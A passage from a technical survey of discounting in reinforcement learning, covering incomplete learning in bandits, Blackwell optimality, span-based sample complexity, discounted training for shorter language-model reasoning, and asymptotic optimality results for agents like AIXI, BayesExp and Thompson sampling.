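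*Rationally Biased Learning* (2017) applies the rule to a choice between a sure payoff and an unknown option. The agent experiments only while the index is higher than the sure payoff. Once it stops, it receives no new evidence, so the index never changes and the agent never resumes.

Even an agent that starts out willing to experiment can stop too early if the payouts are random. Suppose the unknown arm pays 1 with probability either 0.8 or 0.2, with both equally likely at first, and the alternative still pays a sure 0.6. Each success multiplies the odds that the arm is good by 4, and each failure divides them by 4. The table shows when an optimal agent gives up on the unknown arm, and how often it does so when the arm is good.

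| $\gamma$ | Gives up when failures lead successes by | Chance of abandoning a good arm for ever |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 25% |
| 0.99 | 3 | 1.6% |
| 0.999 | 4 | 0.4% |

These agents are making no mistake by their own standard, since they would expect to lose more discounted reward from further trials than they would gain. Economists call the result incomplete learning. *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) traces its study to Michael Rothschild, who showed in 1974 that a seller who discounts future profits and chooses optimally from a finite set of prices may never learn what customers will pay.

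Harrison and colleagues study a seller who knows that one of two demand curves is right. In their linear example, a customer offered price $x$ buys with probability $1.4 - 0.9x$ or $0.8 - 0.3x$. At a price of 1, both curves give probability 0.5, so the seller learns nothing from sales at that price. The best price is about 0.78 under the first curve and 1.33 under the second, and charging 1 loses 8% or 6% of the attainable revenue, respectively. A seller who considers only the next customer, and gives the second curve a probability of 2/3, charges exactly 1 and never learns more. Andrew McLennan had shown in 1984 that prices can settle at such an uninformative level even if the seller takes all future profits into account but discounts them. Harrison and colleagues modify the short-sighted policy to avoid uninformative prices, which keeps the total expected loss below a fixed bound however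 many customers arrive.

*Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation* (Brezzi and Lai, 2000) extended Rothschild's result to discounted bandits more generally. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) stresses that the discount is essential, since F. P. Kelly proved in 1981 that the corresponding undiscounted rule leads to complete learning.

The index rule also depends on geometric discounting over an infinite horizon. *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2015) points out that all proofs of Gittins's theorem use both assumptions, and that the theorem is false in general for other discounts. For example, the quadratic agent's index for the one-pull arm, computed from the weights remaining at each step, passes 0.6 at step 13, so an index rule would try the arm 12 steps too early. Such errors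 can be small in practice. In the paper's experiments with two arms and short horizons, the index rule and the Bayes-optimal policy behaved almost identically.

### Growing horizons and the Bayes-optimal agent

The quadratic agent's eventual success with the unknown arm is an instance of a general theorem in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (Hutter, 2002). A policy is self-optimising for a class of environments if its value converges to the optimum in every one of them. Hutter proved that if any policy is self-optimising for a class, the Bayes-optimal agent for that class is too.

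The proof compares the Bayes-optimal policy with a sequence of policies $\pi_t$, one for each age. Let $w_t(\nu)$ be the weight of environment $\nu$ after the agent has updated on its history, and let $\mu$ be the true environment. Then

$$w_t(\mu)\,\big[V^*_\mu - V^{\text{Bayes}}_\mu\big] \;\le\; \sum_{\nu} w_t(\nu)\,\big[V^*_\nu - V^{\pi_t}_\nu\big].$$

The left side is one term of the Bayes-optimal agent's average loss across all candidate environments. The right side is the average loss of $\pi_t$, which is at least as large because the Bayes-optimal agent has the highest average value by definition. If the loss of $\pi_t$ goes to zero in every candidate, so does the right side. With probability 1, the weight of the true environment does not shrink to zero, so the Bayes-optimal agent's loss in that environment must go to zero.

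It remains to find suitable policies $\pi_t$. For MDPs, Hutter's $\pi_t$ ignores the whole history, acts at random for $\Delta$ steps, estimates the transition probabilities from those steps, and then follows the best policy for these estimates. The estimates have an error of order $1/\sqrt{\Delta}$. Exploration lowers the agent's value by at most the share of discount weight that falls on those $\Delta$ steps. Under the quadratic discount this share is $\Delta/(t+\Delta)$, so at step 1,000,000 an agent can explore for 10,000 steps while losing at most 1% of its value. With $\gamma = 0.99$, 100 steps hold 63% of the weight at any age, so an agent with this discount can't explore for longer and longer without losing nearly all of its value.

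Hutter's condition is that the ratio $\gamma_{t+1}/\gamma_t$ approaches 1, which holds for the weights $1/t^2$ but not for geometric weights. Leike adds that a bounded horizon can make the Bayes-optimal agent fail even in these simple environments, because its prior may be so pessimistic about untried actions that the agent never tries them. The unknown arm with $p = 0.1$ is a small example of this.

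The theorem covers more MDPs than the word "ergodic" suggests, because Hutter calls an MDP ergodic if at least one policy visits every state infinitely often. This includes every MDP that is weakly communicating, as defined in the table of environment classes. After a mistake in such an MDP, the agent loses only the time it takes to get back, and if its horizon keeps growing, any fixed amount of time eventually becomes a negligible part of it. The agent's candidates must form a countable class, but this class can include every such MDP with rational transition probabilities.

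The theorem gives no rate of convergence for discounted value, but Hutter gives one for an undiscounted agent with a lifetime of $m$ steps and finitely many candidates. Exploring for $k$ steps loses about $k/m$ of the average reward and leaves an error of order $1/\sqrt{k}$. These balance at $k = m^{2/3}$, so the loss is of order $m^{-1/3}$. For a lifetime of a million steps, this means roughly 10,000 steps of exploration and a loss of about 1%, apart from constants that depend on the environment.

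Hutter also proved that the Bayes-optimal policy is Pareto-optimal under any discount, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every candidate environment and better in one. The geometric agent that never tries the unknown arm is Pareto-optimal, because any policy that tries the arm gets less reward if the arm gives none. Pareto-optimality therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent learns.

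### Blackwell optimality

In a known MDP the agent has nothing to learn, but unlike in a known bandit, the discount can still change the best policy. Suppose an agent in a base state can collect 1 and stay there, or enter a loop that pays 0, 0 and 4 and then returns to the base state. The loop averages 4/3 per step. Judged from the base state under a geometric discount, its normalised value is

$$\frac{4\gamma^2}{1+\gamma+\gamma^2},$$

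which exceeds 1 when $3\gamma^2 - \gamma - 1 > 0$, that is, when $\gamma > (1+\sqrt{13})/6 \approx 0.768$. An agent with a smaller $\gamma$ stays put for ever, and one with a larger $\gamma$ goes round the loop for ever.

The loop is the Blackwell-optimal policy, a concept David Blackwell introduced in 1962. A policy is Blackwell-optimal if it is optimal for every $\gamma$ sufficiently close to 1. Every MDP with finitely many states and actions has such a policy. A Blackwell-optimal policy maximises average reward and also avoids temporary losses that don't affect the average, so a policy that delays joining the loop is not Blackwell-optimal.

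The set of optimal policies stops changing once $\gamma$ exceeds the Blackwell discount factor, which is 0.768 here. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, credit Julien Grand-Clément and Marek Petrik with introducing the concept in 2023. A designer who knew this number could maximise average reward by solving an ordinary discounted problem with any larger $\gamma$.

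However, no single $\gamma$ is large enough for all MDPs. One reason is that the two options can have nearly equal average rewards. If the loop gives rewards of 0, 0 and 3.03, its average is only 1% higher than the steady reward, and the agent prefers it only when $\gamma$ is above 0.990. If the last reward is 3.003 instead, $\gamma$ must be above 0.999. Another reason is that the delay can be long. A loop that gives a reward of 252 after 125 steps of zero reward doubles the average reward, but an agent with $\gamma = 0.99$ still prefers the steady 1.

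An agent with the quadratic discount takes the steady reward for its first six steps and the original loop from step 7 onwards, the first step at which the ratio of successive weights, $t/(t+2)$, exceeds 0.768. Because this ratio approaches 1, it eventually exceeds any threshold below 1. However, the agent's best action depends on its age as well as the state. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* that a geometrically discounted MDP always has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, while a fixed lifetime generally requires one that changes over time. Geometric problems are therefore simpler to solve.

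### How close to 1 is close enough?

A designer who will accept a small loss of average reward doesn't need the exact Blackwell discount factor. The discount factor required depends on how much the starting state affects total reward. Let $\rho^*$ be the best average reward, and let the bias $h(s)$ of a state $s$ be the total amount by which the rewards from $s$ onwards exceed this average under a Blackwell-optimal policy. The span $H$ is the difference between the largest and the smallest bias. In the loop that pays 0, 0 and 4, the bias rises by 4/3 with each of the two steps towards the payment, so the span is 8/3.

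Under a geometric discount, the normalised value of the Blackwell-optimal policy in state $s$ is

$$\rho^* + (1-\gamma)\,\big[h(s) - \bar h\big],$$

where $\bar h$ is a weighted average of the bias over later states. The value is therefore at least $\rho^* - (1-\gamma)H$ in every state, and the policy that is optimal for this discount does at least as well everywhere. Now draw the agent's starting state from the states that this second policy visits in the long run, in proportion to how often it visits them. The expected reward is then the policy's average reward at every step, so its normalised value is, on average, its average reward too. The average reward of the discounted-optimal policy is thus at most $(1-\gamma)H$ below the best. Setting $\gamma = 1 - \varepsilon/H$ limits the loss to $\varepsilon$.

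To guarantee that the agent takes the better of the two options, $\varepsilon$ has to be smaller than the gap between their averages. The table compares the resulting bound with the true threshold for the three loops. (The largest reward here is above 1, but rescaling the rewards changes none of the thresholds.)

| Loop | Average reward | Beats a steady 1 for $\gamma$ above | Span $H$ | Bound on $\gamma$ |
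|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 4 | 1.33 | 0.768 | 2.67 | 0.875 |
| 0, 0, 3.03 | 1.01 | 0.990 | 2.02 | 0.995 |
| 125 steps of 0, then 252 | 2 | 0.990 | 250 | 0.996 |

*Span-Based Optimal Sample Complexity for Weakly Communicating and General Average Reward MDPs* (Zurek and Chen, 2024) uses this reduction to determine how much data a learner needs. The learner has a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action. It estimates the transition probabilities, solves the estimated MDP with a discount of this kind, and uses the resulting policy. In a weakly communicating MDP, it needs about $H/\varepsilon^2$ samples for each state-action pair, ignoring constants and logarithms, and no method can do better in general. For $H = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that is about 100,000 samples per pair, with $\gamma$ near 0.999. The best previous bound for the same reduction was $H/\varepsilon^3$,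 or 10 million.

Two observations account for the improvement. First, as *Span-Based Optimal Sample Complexity for Average Reward MDPs* (2023) explains, the discounted problem needs only a rough solution. Before normalisation, its values are as large as $1/(1-\gamma) = H/\varepsilon$, and an error of $H$ in them is small enough. Second, the total discounted reward varies less than earlier bounds assumed. Because it can be as large as $1/(1-\gamma)$, those bounds allowed for a variance of up to $1/(1-\gamma)^2$. But under a good policy, no change of state alters the agent's expected future reward by much more than $H$, so the variance is only of order $H/(1-\gamma)$.

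The span $H$ is not enough to set the discount factor if some choices are irreversible. In Zurek and Chen's example, one action leads to a reward of 0.5 per step forever. The other gives a reward of 1 per step for $T$ steps on average, then 0 forever. The span is zero, yet a discounting agent chooses correctly only if $\gamma$ exceeds $T/(T+1)$. Zurek and Chen therefore add to the span a transient time $B$, the longest expected time that any policy spends in states it will eventually leave for good. With $\gamma = 1 - \varepsilon/(B+H)$, the loss is at most $3\varepsilon$ in every finite MDP.

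Either way, the designer must know something about the environment in advance. Zurek and Chen prove that no fixed number of samples can reliably distinguish an MDP with span 1 from some other MDP with an arbitrarily large span. An upper bound on $H$ is enough, and the designer can estimate one from the diameter, the longest expected time to get from one state to another by the fastest route. But the diameter may be far larger than the span, which makes $\gamma$ larger than necessary and requires more samples.

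### An argument that the discount makes no difference

The step that turned discounted values into average reward also supports an objection to discounting. Abhishek Naik, Richard Sutton and colleagues argued in 2019 that discounting is not a meaningful objective for continuing tasks if the agent has to approximate. When an agent can store a separate choice for every state, one policy is best in all states at once, and nobody has to decide which states matter more. A neural network shares its parameters between states, so improving its behaviour in one state may make it worse in another. To rank the policies it can represent, we need a weight for each state. The natural choice is how often the policy visits the state in the long run, $d_\pi(s)$. But then, for values without a normaliser,

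$$\sum_s d_\pi(s)\,V^\pi_\gamma(s) = \rho^\pi + \gamma\rho^\pi + \gamma^2\rho^\pi + \dots = \frac{\rho^\pi}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\rho^\pi$ is the average reward of policy $\pi$. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ is the same for every policy, so the ranking is by average reward whatever the value of $\gamma$. The same is true of any other discount. With a normaliser, the weights add up to one and the sum is simply $\rho^\pi$.

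For the original loop with $\gamma = 0.7$, the normalised values in its three states are 0.89, 1.28 and 1.83. Their average is 4/3, which is more than the steady 1. But an agent in the base state compares 0.89 with 1 and stays where it is. The average over visited states includes two states that the agent enters only if it chooses the loop. The main reply to the objection is that the weights $d_\pi$ change with the policy, whereas a discounting agent compares policies from its current state.

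If the designer fixes the distribution of starting states, the discount affects the ranking of policies again, even for a neural network. Fixing this distribution is appropriate for tasks with a real beginning, such as answering a question or treating a patient. In general reinforcement learning, the objection usually doesn't arise, because a history never recurs and a policy may have no long-run distribution over states.

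The objection is convincing for a continuing task with a network and no special starting state. A designer who judges such an agent by its long-run rewards is judging it by average reward, so $\gamma$ is part of the method rather than the goal. It can still be useful there. Zurek and Chen's learner maximises average reward by solving a discounted problem, and the objection does not count against this use.

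### Planning with a smaller discount than the goal's

Even if a discount does define the goal, planning with a smaller one can help. Nan Jiang and colleagues showed in 2015 that an agent with an inaccurate model may find a better policy this way, judged by the original discount. Model errors accumulate over the horizon. If the model puts at most a share $\delta$ of the probability on the wrong next states, the normalised value of a policy can be wrong by up to $\gamma\delta/(1-\gamma+\gamma\delta)$. For $\delta = 0.001$ this is about 0.009 at $\gamma = 0.9$, 0.09 at 0.99 and 0.5, or half the whole range of values, at 0.999. The agent can therefore plan with a larger $\gamma$ as its model improves.

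A smaller $\gamma$ reduces overfitting. With $\gamma = 0$, the agent maximises its immediate reward, so errors in the transition probabilities don't affect its choice. As $\gamma$ increases, more policies can be optimal under some set of estimates, and the agent is more likely to pick one that looks good only because of noise. Wang and colleagues similarly describe the discount as controlling the complexity of the value estimates.

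The protection amounts to assuming that at each step, whatever the agent does, it has a probability $\lambda$ of jumping to a state drawn from a fixed distribution. This acts like a discount, just as a constant risk of stopping does. The jump has the same value after every action, so it doesn't affect which action is best. Planning with $\gamma(1-\lambda)$ therefore gives the same policy as planning with $\gamma$ in an environment with these jumps.

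Suppose a plan has 20 steps, and the agent has tried each step 10 times without a failure. Its model then gives the plan a 100% chance of success. But if each step actually fails 5% of the time, any one step has a 60% chance of succeeding in all 10 trials, and the whole plan has only a 36% chance of success. Multiplying the planning discount by 0.95 accounts for this 5% chance of failure at each step.

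But the smaller discount applies the same correction to steps the agent has tested thousands of times. Rathnam and colleagues pointed out this problem in *Rethinking Discount Regularization* in 2024. Lowering $\gamma$ from 0.99 to 0.9 is like adding one invented observation for every ten real ones. An action that the agent has tried 1,000 times gets 100 invented observations, and one it has tried 10 times gets one, although the second estimate needs more correction. If the data are very uneven, a correction that shrinks as data accumulate makes more sense than a smaller discount.

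### Shorter reasoning in language models

Ayoub and colleagues use a discount to make language models reach correct answers in fewer words. They treat writing an answer as an MDP. The state is the text so far, each action adds a token (a word or part of a word), and the reward is 1 at the end if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Without a discount, a correct answer after 100 tokens is worth the same as one after 1,000, so training doesn't favor the shorter one.

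Let $p$ be the probability that a policy answers correctly, and $L$ the average length of its correct answers. For $\gamma$ close to 1, its discounted value is approximately

$$p\,\big[1 - (1-\gamma)(L-1)\big].$$

As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the term $p$ dominates and length only breaks ties. Ayoub and colleagues prove that a Blackwell-optimal policy has the highest possible accuracy and, among policies with that accuracy, the shortest correct answers on average. For any finite set of questions and policies, some $\gamma$ below 1 is large enough to achieve this on every question.

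A $\gamma$ that is too small lowers accuracy. With $\gamma = 0.999$, a correct answer that takes 100 more tokens counts for about 10% less, so a policy that is always right scores lower than one whose answers are 100 tokens shorter and right 91% of the time. Ayoub and colleagues searched for the smallest $\gamma$ that didn't lower accuracy on the training questions.

They also applied the discount only to the reward for correctness, not to a separate reward for proper formatting, and counted only the reasoning tokens. When they discounted the whole response, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, fell by 0.5 to 1 percentage points, and the models sometimes left out required formatting or dropped zeros from long numbers. They penalized the model for moving too far from a recent copy of itself, which kept it from simply learning to stop early. Shorter answers provide less training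 data, so they gave the discounted models more attempts per question where this made a difference.

The table compares four open models from 2024 after training with and without the discount. All the tests consist of mathematics problems.

| Model | Test | Accuracy without → with discount | Average tokens without → with | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 91.1% → 91.1% | 218 → 170 | 22% |
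| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 64.8% → 64.6% | 491 → 385 | 22% |
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 80.9% → 81.1% | 125 → 109 | 13% |
| Llama 3 8B | MATH | 24.5% → 24.8% | 328 → 258 | 22% |
| Phi-4 | AMC 2023 | 51.0% → 61.0% | 1,134 → 716 | 37% |
| Phi-4 | AIME 2025 | 14.0% → 19.3% | 1,264 → 800 | 37% |
| Phi-4 | Minerva | 28.5% → 29.9% | 554 → 318 | 43% |
| Phi-4 | Olympiad | 36.9% → 35.7% | 1,060 → 708 | 33% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AMC 2023 | 50.0% → 59.5% | 737 → 582 | 21% |
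| Qwen2.5 14B | AIME 2025 | 10.0% → 10.7% | 891 → 700 | 22% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Minerva | 27.2% → 27.4% | 522 → 437 | 16% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Olympiad | 35.1% → 34.8% | 798 → 684 | 14% |

The results for GSM8K and MATH are the most reliable, since they average three training runs with ten evaluations each. Accuracy on these tests barely changed, while answers became 13% to 22% shorter. The large gains on AMC and AIME are less certain, because these tests have only a few dozen problems and the averages cover five evaluations per model.

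Accuracy matched partly because of how Ayoub and colleagues chose the discount. For each model and dataset, they reported the setting with the shortest answers among those that did at least as well in training as the undiscounted model. The experiments therefore show that each of these models has a suitable $\gamma$, but not that one value suits them all. In a separate test on GSM8K with a smaller model, Qwen3 1.7B, lowering $\gamma$ reliably shortened the answers, but too low a value also made more of them wrong.

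## Learning in all computable environments under different discounts

In a bandit or an MDP without traps, an agent needs only a limited number of steps to learn its environment, so if its horizon keeps growing, exploration eventually takes up a small part of the horizon. A computable environment can be much harder to explore, because a reward may come only after a particular sequence of a thousand actions, or after a sequence that gets longer as the agent ages. In the class of all computable environments, a growing horizon can hinder learning, because the agent comes to care about rewards that take longer and longer to find.

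### Strong and weak asymptotic optimality

Lattimore and Hutter define two standards for a learning agent. A policy $\pi$ is strongly asymptotically optimal in a class if, in every environment $\mu$ of the class,

$$V^*_\mu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t}) \to 0$$

with probability 1 on the histories that $\pi$ itself produces. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if this gap goes to zero on average over time:

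$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\big[V^*_\mu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t})\big] \to 0.$$

Strong optimality implies weak optimality. Self-optimising policies have to meet the strong standard on every history, including histories that they would never produce.

A bandit with two arms that pay 0 and 1 illustrates the difference between strong and weak optimality. Suppose an agent pulls the bad arm at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the good arm otherwise. With $\gamma = 0.9$, its value is at least 0.1 too low at each of those steps, however late, so it is not strongly optimal. But only 20 of the first million steps are bad, and the average gap goes to zero, so the agent is weakly optimal. A weakly optimal agent can therefore keep exploring forever if it explores less and less often.

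Both standards measure value with the agent's own discount, so they are easier to meet with a short horizon. Suppose going up gives 1/2 and going down gives 0, except that after 1,000 downs in a row, every further down gives 1. With $\gamma = 0.95$, everything after those 1,000 steps has a weight of about $5 \times 10^{-23}$, so an agent that always goes up is optimal under this discount, although it earns half of what it could in the long run. Under the quadratic discount, unlocking the reward of 1 has a value of at least $t/(t+1000)$, which exceeds 1/2 from step 1,001 onwards. An agent that never finds this reward therefore fails both standards.

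### What no deterministic agent can do

Lattimore and Hutter study the class of all deterministic computable environments. They show that under any computable discount, no deterministic policy is strongly optimal. A deterministic policy picks one action after every history, and Leike later emphasised that their negative results are restricted to such policies.

To prove this, take an environment in which up gives 1/2 and down gives 0. A strongly optimal agent's value must approach 1/2 there, so from some step $T$ on, the agent never goes down for a run of steps that holds a quarter of the remaining discount weight. With $\gamma = 0.95$, such a run is six steps long. A second environment is identical except that, after step $T$, six downs in a row unlock a reward of 1 for every later down. The agent never makes such a run, so it receives the same percepts in both environments and its value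 stays at or below 1/2. Always going down would be worth at least $0.95^6 \approx 0.74$ at every step after $T$.

A different discount changes only the length of the run. This length must be computable, or the second environment would not belong to the class. Lattimore and Hutter think that some incomputable discounts probably allow a strongly optimal policy, but that these would be pathological.

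An agent with a computable policy isn't even weakly optimal, whatever the discount. The environment can run the agent's program, compute which of two actions it will take next, and give a reward of 1 only for the other. The agent then earns 0 forever, although the attainable value is 1. This environment is about as complex as the agent, and Lattimore and Hutter reply that the world is not usually adversarial in this way. They add that the problem could arise in practice if the environment contains another learning agent.

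They leave open whether access to random numbers would help a program, but consider it unlikely. A small change to the construction supports their view. If the environment can compute the agent's action probabilities, it can reward whichever of the two actions is less likely, so the agent's expected reward is little more than half of what is attainable. Agents that are weakly optimal in the whole class must therefore be incomputable, although Leike describes one that a program can approximate by successive guesses that converge.

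### Exploring for as long as one has lived

Lattimore and Hutter prove that no deterministic policy, computable or not, is weakly optimal under the quadratic discount $1/(t(t+1))$. Their proof shows that, to be weakly optimal, an agent with this discount could make only finitely many of the explorations it needs.

Let up give 1/2 and down give 1/4. Suppose that at some step $t$ the agent begins to explore by going down at every step until $2t$. At step $t$, half of the remaining weight lies within this burst, so the agent's value is about 3/8 instead of 1/2. At step $3t/2$, a quarter of the remaining weight still does, so the value is about 1/16 too low. The gap is therefore at least this large for $t/2$ steps, a quarter of the agent's life up to step $2t$. This lowers its average value over those $2t$ steps by about 1/64. (An exact calculation gives 1/16, because the coming burst also lowers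 the agent's value before it starts.)

The agent's age cancels out of this calculation. A burst that starts at step 1,000,000 lowers the average by as much as one that starts at step 1,000, because it is also a thousand times longer. If the agent made infinitely many such bursts, its average value would fall by this amount infinitely often and so could not converge to 1/2. A weakly optimal agent must therefore stop making them after some step $T$.

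The second environment exploits this. It is the same as the first until step $T$. After that, going down at every step from some $t$ to $2t$ unlocks a reward of 1 for every later down. The agent never does this, so it notices no difference and its value is at most 1/2. An agent that goes down for ever from step $t$ gets 1/4 for the first half of its remaining weight and 1 for the second half, which is worth

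$$\tfrac12 \times \tfrac14 + \tfrac12 \times 1 = \tfrac58.$$

The first agent's value is therefore at least 1/8 too low at every late step, and its average value is too. The second environment is computable even if the agent is not, because the environment's program only has to contain the number $T$.

Shorter bursts would keep the loss acceptable, but they would not unlock the hidden reward. The agent also cannot ignore that reward, because half of the discount weight lies beyond the burst. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the second environment is not a problem. At step 1,000 the hidden reward is 1,000 steps away and has almost no weight, so the best policy is to keep going up.

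### Short bursts under a constant horizon

For geometric discounting, Lattimore and Hutter construct a weakly optimal agent. It has a list of all deterministic computable environments and normally acts optimally for the first one on the list that agrees with its history. At each step $i$, it also has probability $1/i$ of starting a burst of $\log i$ random actions.

The proof first shows that the agent's model eventually stops changing. Once an environment on the list contradicts the history, it always will, so the agent only moves down the list. The agent can't move past the true environment, because that environment never contradicts the history.

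Next, suppose the final model's plans are clearly worse than the best ones often enough that the average gap does not vanish. With a bounded horizon, two plans can differ much in value only if they lead to different percepts within some fixed number $h$ of steps. So whenever the plans are clearly worse, the right sequence of about $h$ actions would refute the model. With probability 1, infinitely many bursts start at such moments, and from some point on they are all longer than $h$. With two actions, each burst has a chance of about $2^{-h}$ of containing the right sequence. This chance does not shrink over time, so one of the bursts eventually refutes the model, which contradicts the assumption that it was final.

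The bursts do little harm. With $\gamma = 0.95$, 99% of the weight lies in the next 90 steps, so a burst matters only while it lasts and for about 90 steps before it. On average, the bursts affect only about a thousand of the first million steps, or 0.1%, and this share goes to zero as the number of steps grows.

The theorem doesn't bound how long the agent takes to learn. Suppose only one sequence of 14 actions reveals the better plan. A random burst contains it with probability $2^{-14}$, so the agent needs about 16,000 bursts on average. It starts only about $\ln n$ bursts in its first $n$ steps, so it would need around $10^{7{,}000}$ steps, by which time the rewards that mattered to it at the start are long past.

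The agent can replace random numbers with a fixed infinite sequence of zeros and ones that passes every computable test for randomness, which makes its policy deterministic. The agent is still incomputable, because no program can produce such a sequence, and no program can list all the computable environments and nothing else.

### Horizons between constant and linear

In 2011 Lattimore and Hutter had proofs only for the geometric and quadratic discounts. They conjectured that their agent could be adapted to any horizon that stays below a multiple of $\log t$, and that no weakly optimal policy exists if the horizon exceeds a fixed multiple of the agent's age infinitely often. They left open a full classification of discounts, including those with horizons between these two cases, such as $\sqrt t$.

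According to Leike, Lattimore's 2013 doctoral thesis mostly settled which discounts allow learning in all computable environments. If the ratio of horizon to age does not go to zero, no deterministic policy is weakly optimal in this class of environments. If the ratio does go to zero and the horizon never shrinks, the agent BayesExp is weakly optimal. The table applies these results to the discounts from the earlier sections.

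| Discount | Half-weight horizon at step 1,000,000 | Relative to the agent's age | Does a deterministic weakly optimal policy exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric ($\gamma = 0.95$) | 14 | 0.0014% | yes (2011) |
| Subgeometric | ≈ 1,400 | 0.14%, shrinking | yes (2013) |
| Quadratic | 1,000,000 | 100% | no (2011) |
| Power ($\beta = 1.5$) | ≈ 3 million | 300% | no (2013) |
| Near-harmonic | ≈ $10^{12}$ | a million times, growing | no (2013) |

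The negative results therefore cover power discounting, which Hutter favoured. Replacing the discount with Legg and Hutter's bound on total reward does not help. Lattimore and Hutter point out that all their negative results still hold under that bound, but the positive one does not.

### Learning the value of one's own policy

An agent may predict very well without acting well. Its horizon determines how accurate its predictions must be for it to learn the value of its own policy, as in Leike's theorem above.

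His theorem compares the probabilities that the agent's model and the true environment assign to future events. The model merges strongly with the environment if the largest difference between these probabilities, over all events including those about the infinite future, goes to zero. The value of a policy is an expected average of rewards between 0 and 1, so the model's estimate of it is off by at most this difference. Strong merging therefore suffices under every discount. A Bayesian mixture that gives the true environment positive weight merges strongly with it along the agent's own path.

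The model and the environment merge weakly if the difference between their probabilities goes to zero for events within any fixed number of steps. With a bounded horizon, weak merging is enough for the value estimates to become accurate. If the predictions become accurate only on average over time, so do the value estimates, again with a bounded horizon. This last result applies to the speed prior, which penalises slow programs, provided that the true environment is simple enough to predict in polynomial time.

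Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 at every step forever, but its model assigns probability $1/(t+1)$ to a permanent breakdown after step $t$. At step 1,000,000, the model's predictions for the next 100 steps are off by only 0.01%, and they keep improving. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the model's estimate of the robot's value is 0.98 at step 1,000 and approaches the correct value of 1. Under the quadratic discount, the estimate stays close to 1/2 because the horizon grows as fast as the risk per step shrinks, so the total risk over the horizon does not vanish.

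A Bayesian robot avoids this error if it initially gives half its weight to a model in which it never breaks down. Under the other model, the probability of surviving until step $t$ is only $1/t$, so if the robot survives that long, that model's weight falls to about $1/t$.

None of this makes the agent optimal, because it learns only the value of its own policy. The agent that never tries a bandit's unknown arm predicts its own reward of 0.6 perfectly, even if the other arm gives a reward of 1.

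### Why AIXI stops exploring

Hutter conjectured that AIXI is weakly optimal in all computable environments. Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010. He showed that a Bayes-optimal agent with a fixed prior over these environments eventually stops exploring in some of them and then misses rewards that appear later.

Leike gives a short version of the proof. In environment $\mu$, staying put gives reward 1/2 at every step. Exploring takes the agent through a corridor with reward 0 and then back to the start. If the agent enters at step $t$, the corridor is long enough to cover all but $1/t$ of the agent's remaining discount weight. If it enters at step 1,000, this requires 135 steps with $\gamma = 0.95$ and 999,000 steps with the quadratic discount.

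Suppose the agent entered the corridor infinitely often. The true value of entering at step $t$ is at most $1/t$, so by on-policy convergence the agent's own estimate would also approach zero. Because $\mu$ is deterministic and always consistent with the history, its weight never falls below the prior weight $w(\mu)$, so the agent always estimates that staying put is worth at least $w(\mu)/2$. If $w(\mu) = 0.01$, this bound is 0.005, and the true value of entering is below it from step 201 onwards. The agent's estimate for entering would eventually fall below the bound too. Since a Bayes-optimal agent does not choose an option it estimates to be worse, it never enters the corridor after some step $t_0$.

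If the environment changes after $t_0$ so that exploring would lead to a reward of 1 at every step, the agent still doesn't explore, so it never discovers the change and its value stays at 1/2 instead of 1. Orseau calls this the good enough effect, since the agent stops exploring when it expects to lose more reward by exploring than it would gain.

A growing horizon prevents this in an MDP without traps, but not here, because the corridor grows along with the horizon. Under every computable discount, an agent that explores therefore gives up almost all of its value.

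### Exploring for one effective horizon

BayesExp corrects this by adding exploration to a Bayes-optimal agent. It uses a threshold $\varepsilon_t$ that slowly shrinks to zero. At each decision it computes the most information it can expect to gain about which environment it is in over the next $H_t(\varepsilon_t)$ steps. If this exceeds $\varepsilon_t$, BayesExp follows the policy that achieves it for all $H_t(\varepsilon_t)$ steps. Otherwise it takes one Bayes-optimal step and checks again. It does not seek out pure noise, because noise is unpredictable in every candidate environment and so gives no information about which one is true.

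BayesExp's guarantee covers any countable class of stochastic environments. It requires that the horizon never shrinks and that $H_t(\varepsilon_t)/\varepsilon_t$ grows more slowly than $t$. This ratio roughly measures the total time spent exploring. The agent can gain only a limited amount of information, so by step $t$ it has at most on the order of $1/\varepsilon_t$ exploration phases, each lasting up to $H_t(\varepsilon_t)$ steps. With the threshold $\varepsilon_t$ at 0.1, the ratio under the subgeometric discount is about 4.6% of $t$ at step 1,000,000 and 0.46% at step 100,000,000, so there is room to lower the threshold gradually. Under the quadratic discount, the ratio at the same threshold is $90t$, and lowering the threshold increases it.

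William Thompson proposed Thompson sampling for bandits in 1933, and *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) extended it to general environments. To explore, the agent draws one environment at random according to its current weights, follows the optimal policy for that environment for $H_t(\varepsilon_t)$ steps, and then draws again.

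The agent has to stick with each draw because a hidden reward may take many steps to reach. Suppose environments in which six downs unlock a reward have 10% of the weight. An agent that draws once and keeps its draw takes all six steps with probability 0.1, while one that draws again at every step does so with probability $0.1^6$, or one in a million.

Leike gives an intuitive explanation of why Thompson sampling works. If the agent draws an environment that overestimates the rewards available, it receives less than expected and learns that the environment is wrong. If it draws one that underestimates them, it may not discover the error while following that environment's policy. But the agent also keeps drawing environments whose policies work well, and the higher rewards from those policies are evidence against the environments that underestimate. The full proof for stochastic environments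 uses a different argument, since a lower reward than expected may be due to chance.

Leike and colleagues prove that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean, which requires the expected gap between optimal and actual value to go to zero:

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}\big[V^*_\mu(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi}_\mu(h_{<t})\big] \to 0.$$

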